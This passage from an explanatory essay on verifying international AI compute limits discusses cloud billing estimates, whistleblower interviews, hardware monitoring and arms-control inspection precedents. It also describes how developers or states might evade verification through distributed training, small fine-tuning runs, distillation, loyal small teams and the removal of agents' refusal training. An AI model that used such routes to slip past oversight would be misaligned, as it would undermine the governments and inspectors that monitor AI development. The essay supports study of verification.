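Cloud companies could do a simpler version now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they estimate each customer's compute from billed chip-hours and a default utilisation, and report it twice a year to accredited auditors or to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The companies would have to share information, because a customer can rent from several of them. These figures are valuable because the developer doesn't write them, but they depend heavily on the default. For the developer in the example, the reported compute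 would be 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP with a default of 40 per cent and 6.3 × 10^24 with a default of 23 per cent.

### Where compute is a poor measure

Even a perfect count of operations may not reveal much about how dangerous a model is. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most appropriate one at present. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that limits on training compute work only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are not dangerous, and both conditions are weakening.

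*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years, or 257,000 chip-hours on the chips in the example. The 3.1 million unexplained hours would then be enough to train twelve such models. A margin of error that is tolerable when an agreement begins can therefore become a serious gap within a few years, even if the meters remain just as accurate.

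Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes compute a poorer measure of ability. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating its training, and the EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. A data provenance log would show the source of the outputs if the developer recorded it.

Fine-tuning can take even less compute. Training the 70-billion-weight model on another billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 290 chip-hours. A billion tokens is a lot of text on one subject and could be enough to give a model specialist knowledge or weaken its safety training. No form of compute accounting will detect 290 chip-hours in a data centre that logs 7.5 million.

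A developer might also spread a large run over many small sites. Rahman estimates that for a run of 10^25 FLOP this would cost about three times as much as training in one place, although the largest published run of this kind was about a twentieth of that size. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic and recommends chip registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections and intelligence work. A registry helps because spread-out training wastes compute, so the developer has more chips to hide. Inspectors could also monitor smaller sites, but *The Closing Window* points out that this makes the system more intrusive.

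Limits on training don't cover use, either. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that when a published model runs on a consumer's own machine, there is no network operator through whom anyone could monitor it.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can maintain a fixed limit on compute or capability forever. They think verification should focus on the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before cheaper training makes those abilities widespread. If preparing defences takes longer than expected, states could also limit chip production, at considerable cost. Gaining time to prepare seems a more realistic aim than permanent control, but it would do nothing about the 290-hour fine-tuning run on a model that already exists.

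Most of these trends weaken records less than they weaken compute monitoring. A small fine-tuning run still leaves a dataset, a settings file and a line in the job log, and distillation leaves a file of the outputs used for training. But these records help only if the developer discloses them, and both methods will probably miss a small run that isn't in the files.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

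The people who worked on an undeclared training run know about it and are potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors credited in developers' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini models. Many more people build and maintain the data centres, sell the parts and pay the invoices. Hiding a data centre therefore involves more potential witnesses than mislabelling a job inside a known one.

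An open telephone line isn't enough if the Prover is a state that watches its engineers. Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover regularly send all the relevant employees to an office that the Verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so its length wouldn't reveal who had reported something. The employees could also read the parts of the declaration about their own work, and an engineer who knows nothing about the treaty might notice that a project she spent four months on is missing.

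Interviews test whether a declaration is complete, which fingerprinting a file or repeating a segment of training cannot do. They depend on the right people attending. To check this, the Verifier could compare the list of attendees with published papers and social media, and ask questions that only someone in the stated job could answer.

Paying whistleblowers also helps. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, reported awarding whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information leads to. But rewards also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when other evidence confirms the report.

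Interviews let the Verifier seek information without waiting for somebody to volunteer it. If 3.1 million chip-hours are missing, inspectors can ask several cluster engineers separately what the machines were doing in a particular week, then compare their answers with one another and with the job log. Interviews are also one of the few ways to learn what a developer knew about a risk but never wrote down. However, a well-rehearsed group can lie consistently, and Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could easily abuse them.

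Intelligence agencies can work without the Prover's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspections. But other countries may be unable to check the evidence, and an accuser may refuse to show it in order to protect its sources.

Nobody knows how often these methods would expose a hidden training run. A state can choose a small, loyal team and tell each member as little as possible. Automation makes that easier, though officials, managers and data-centre staff would still know something. If each insider has an independent 3 per cent chance of speaking up, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one does is 60 per cent for a team of 30 but only 14 per cent for a team of five. Baker and colleagues mention that developers could train AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them,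 though people who wanted to cheat could remove that training.

### Hardware first, layers, or documents

Shavit and much of the writing on treaties prioritise monitoring hardware. Baker and colleagues support this choice by comparing the resources AI needs. Data and algorithms take up hardly any space, and electricity and water have many other uses. Advanced chips are bulky and specialised, so inspectors can monitor them without looking into much else. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because there are few chipmakers and many places to hide a building.

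None of these proposals relies on hardware alone. Shavit's inspectors, for example, need training transcripts to interpret the memory snapshots they collect. The disagreement is over where to spend money and political effort first. For a treaty between rivals, the case for starting with chips is strong, because a state that controls its companies, courts and witnesses can fabricate any document it likes but can't show inspectors a chip that it has moved elsewhere.

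Supporters of layered schemes think every method will sometimes fail, so Baker and colleagues combine three hardware layers with three that rely on people. If three layers each caught 60 per cent of violations independently, together they would catch about 94 per cent. But it is easy to overstate how independent the layers are, because several hardware methods compare their readings with the same declaration. If the Prover has corrupted both the reference recording and the log, two layers may fail together. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies add more because they don't need the declaration.

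*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, tests the layered approach against deliberately pessimistic assumptions: training can spread over many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and even military and intelligence uses of AI might need checking without exposing secrets. It concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. One version of the approach would need purpose-built monitoring devices in data centres and a shared data centre, checked by both sides, where they could run tests on secret material.

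Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technology needs years of work, but argue that access can often replace it. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and briefly examine code. They could also restrict the connections between small groups of chips, so that each group could answer users' questions but not take part efficiently in a large training run. Those restrictions would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment. This much access would be a lot to ask of a rival state, so the approach depends more on political will than on new technology.

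Others doubt that hardware monitoring is worthwhile or feasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the scholar Mueller's position the strongest sceptical one in the literature. He regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. Baker and colleagues share some of the worry about intrusion, warning that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. They limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months.

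Mueller's objection is weaker against a limited monitoring system than against a universal one. A registry that covers most advanced chips would still make a large secret training run slower and more expensive. But if training spread across many sites becomes cheap, monitoring would have to cover ever smaller sites, and his objection would be stronger.

Within one country, documents and legal duties may be enough. The European Commission describes its approach as collaborative and staged, with informal contact during training, and it expects to send more requests for information to companies that stay outside the Code of Practice. Such a regulator can fine a company for a false answer, and a court can order the company to produce its emails. Scher and Thiergart accept that domestic regulation could control the most advanced AI, at least for a while, if the United States kept its lead through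 export controls and protected its model weights from theft.

The case for relying on documents alone depends on whether anyone tests them. Gujarat's factories had audits, legal limits and a regulator, yet most of the reports that showed chimney dust within the limit came from factories that exceeded it. If an AI developer rents its chips, a regulator could test the training log fairly well by comparing it with the cloud company's bills, with little need for new hardware. The case is much weaker for developers that own their data centres. A sealed electricity meter and occasional inspections of job logs would add a little monitoring there, far less than a treaty would need.

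### Inspectors in 33 arms control treaties

If states agree to inspect one another's data centres, they must decide who sends the inspectors. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for guidance in Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years. Treaties with many parties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for two-party treaties. Institutions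 were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as unattended cameras and seals.

All ten clauses forbidding interference with a state's own surveillance, such as its satellites, were in two-party treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty should include such protection, which would be new. It would make the intelligence layer more useful, since a state could object to concealment without proving what was being hidden.

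The database records what states agreed to, so it can't show which inspectors caught more violations. The treaties cited for the surveillance clauses were all between Washington and Moscow, so that part of the pattern may owe much to their unusual relationship. Andersson Sundén and colleagues did the work at a two-day research event in April 2026 and present their design for an AI inspectorate as a set of initial ideas.

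They also list ways the comparison with weapons fails. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons, so inspectors must judge what a model can do. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspection procedures for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997, but those for AI would need constant revision. The example of Votkinsk suggests another difference, since a missile has to leave the factory by road or rail, while a model can be sent over a network cable.

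For a treaty with many members, they propose a new organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Anomalies in the data would trigger some inspections automatically. States have tended not to demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally, and under an automatic rule they would not have to accuse anyone.

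Inspecting a data centre after every alarm would work only if false alarms were very rare. The day-long power test that Kimpson and colleagues simulated wrongly flags about one honest data centre in a thousand each day. Across a thousand honest data centres, that would mean about one needless inspection a day, and host governments would soon lose patience. Baker and colleagues propose a gradual response, in which the Verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and only later demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown or penalties. After most alarms, the Verifier would probably start by requesting the job logs for the hours in question.
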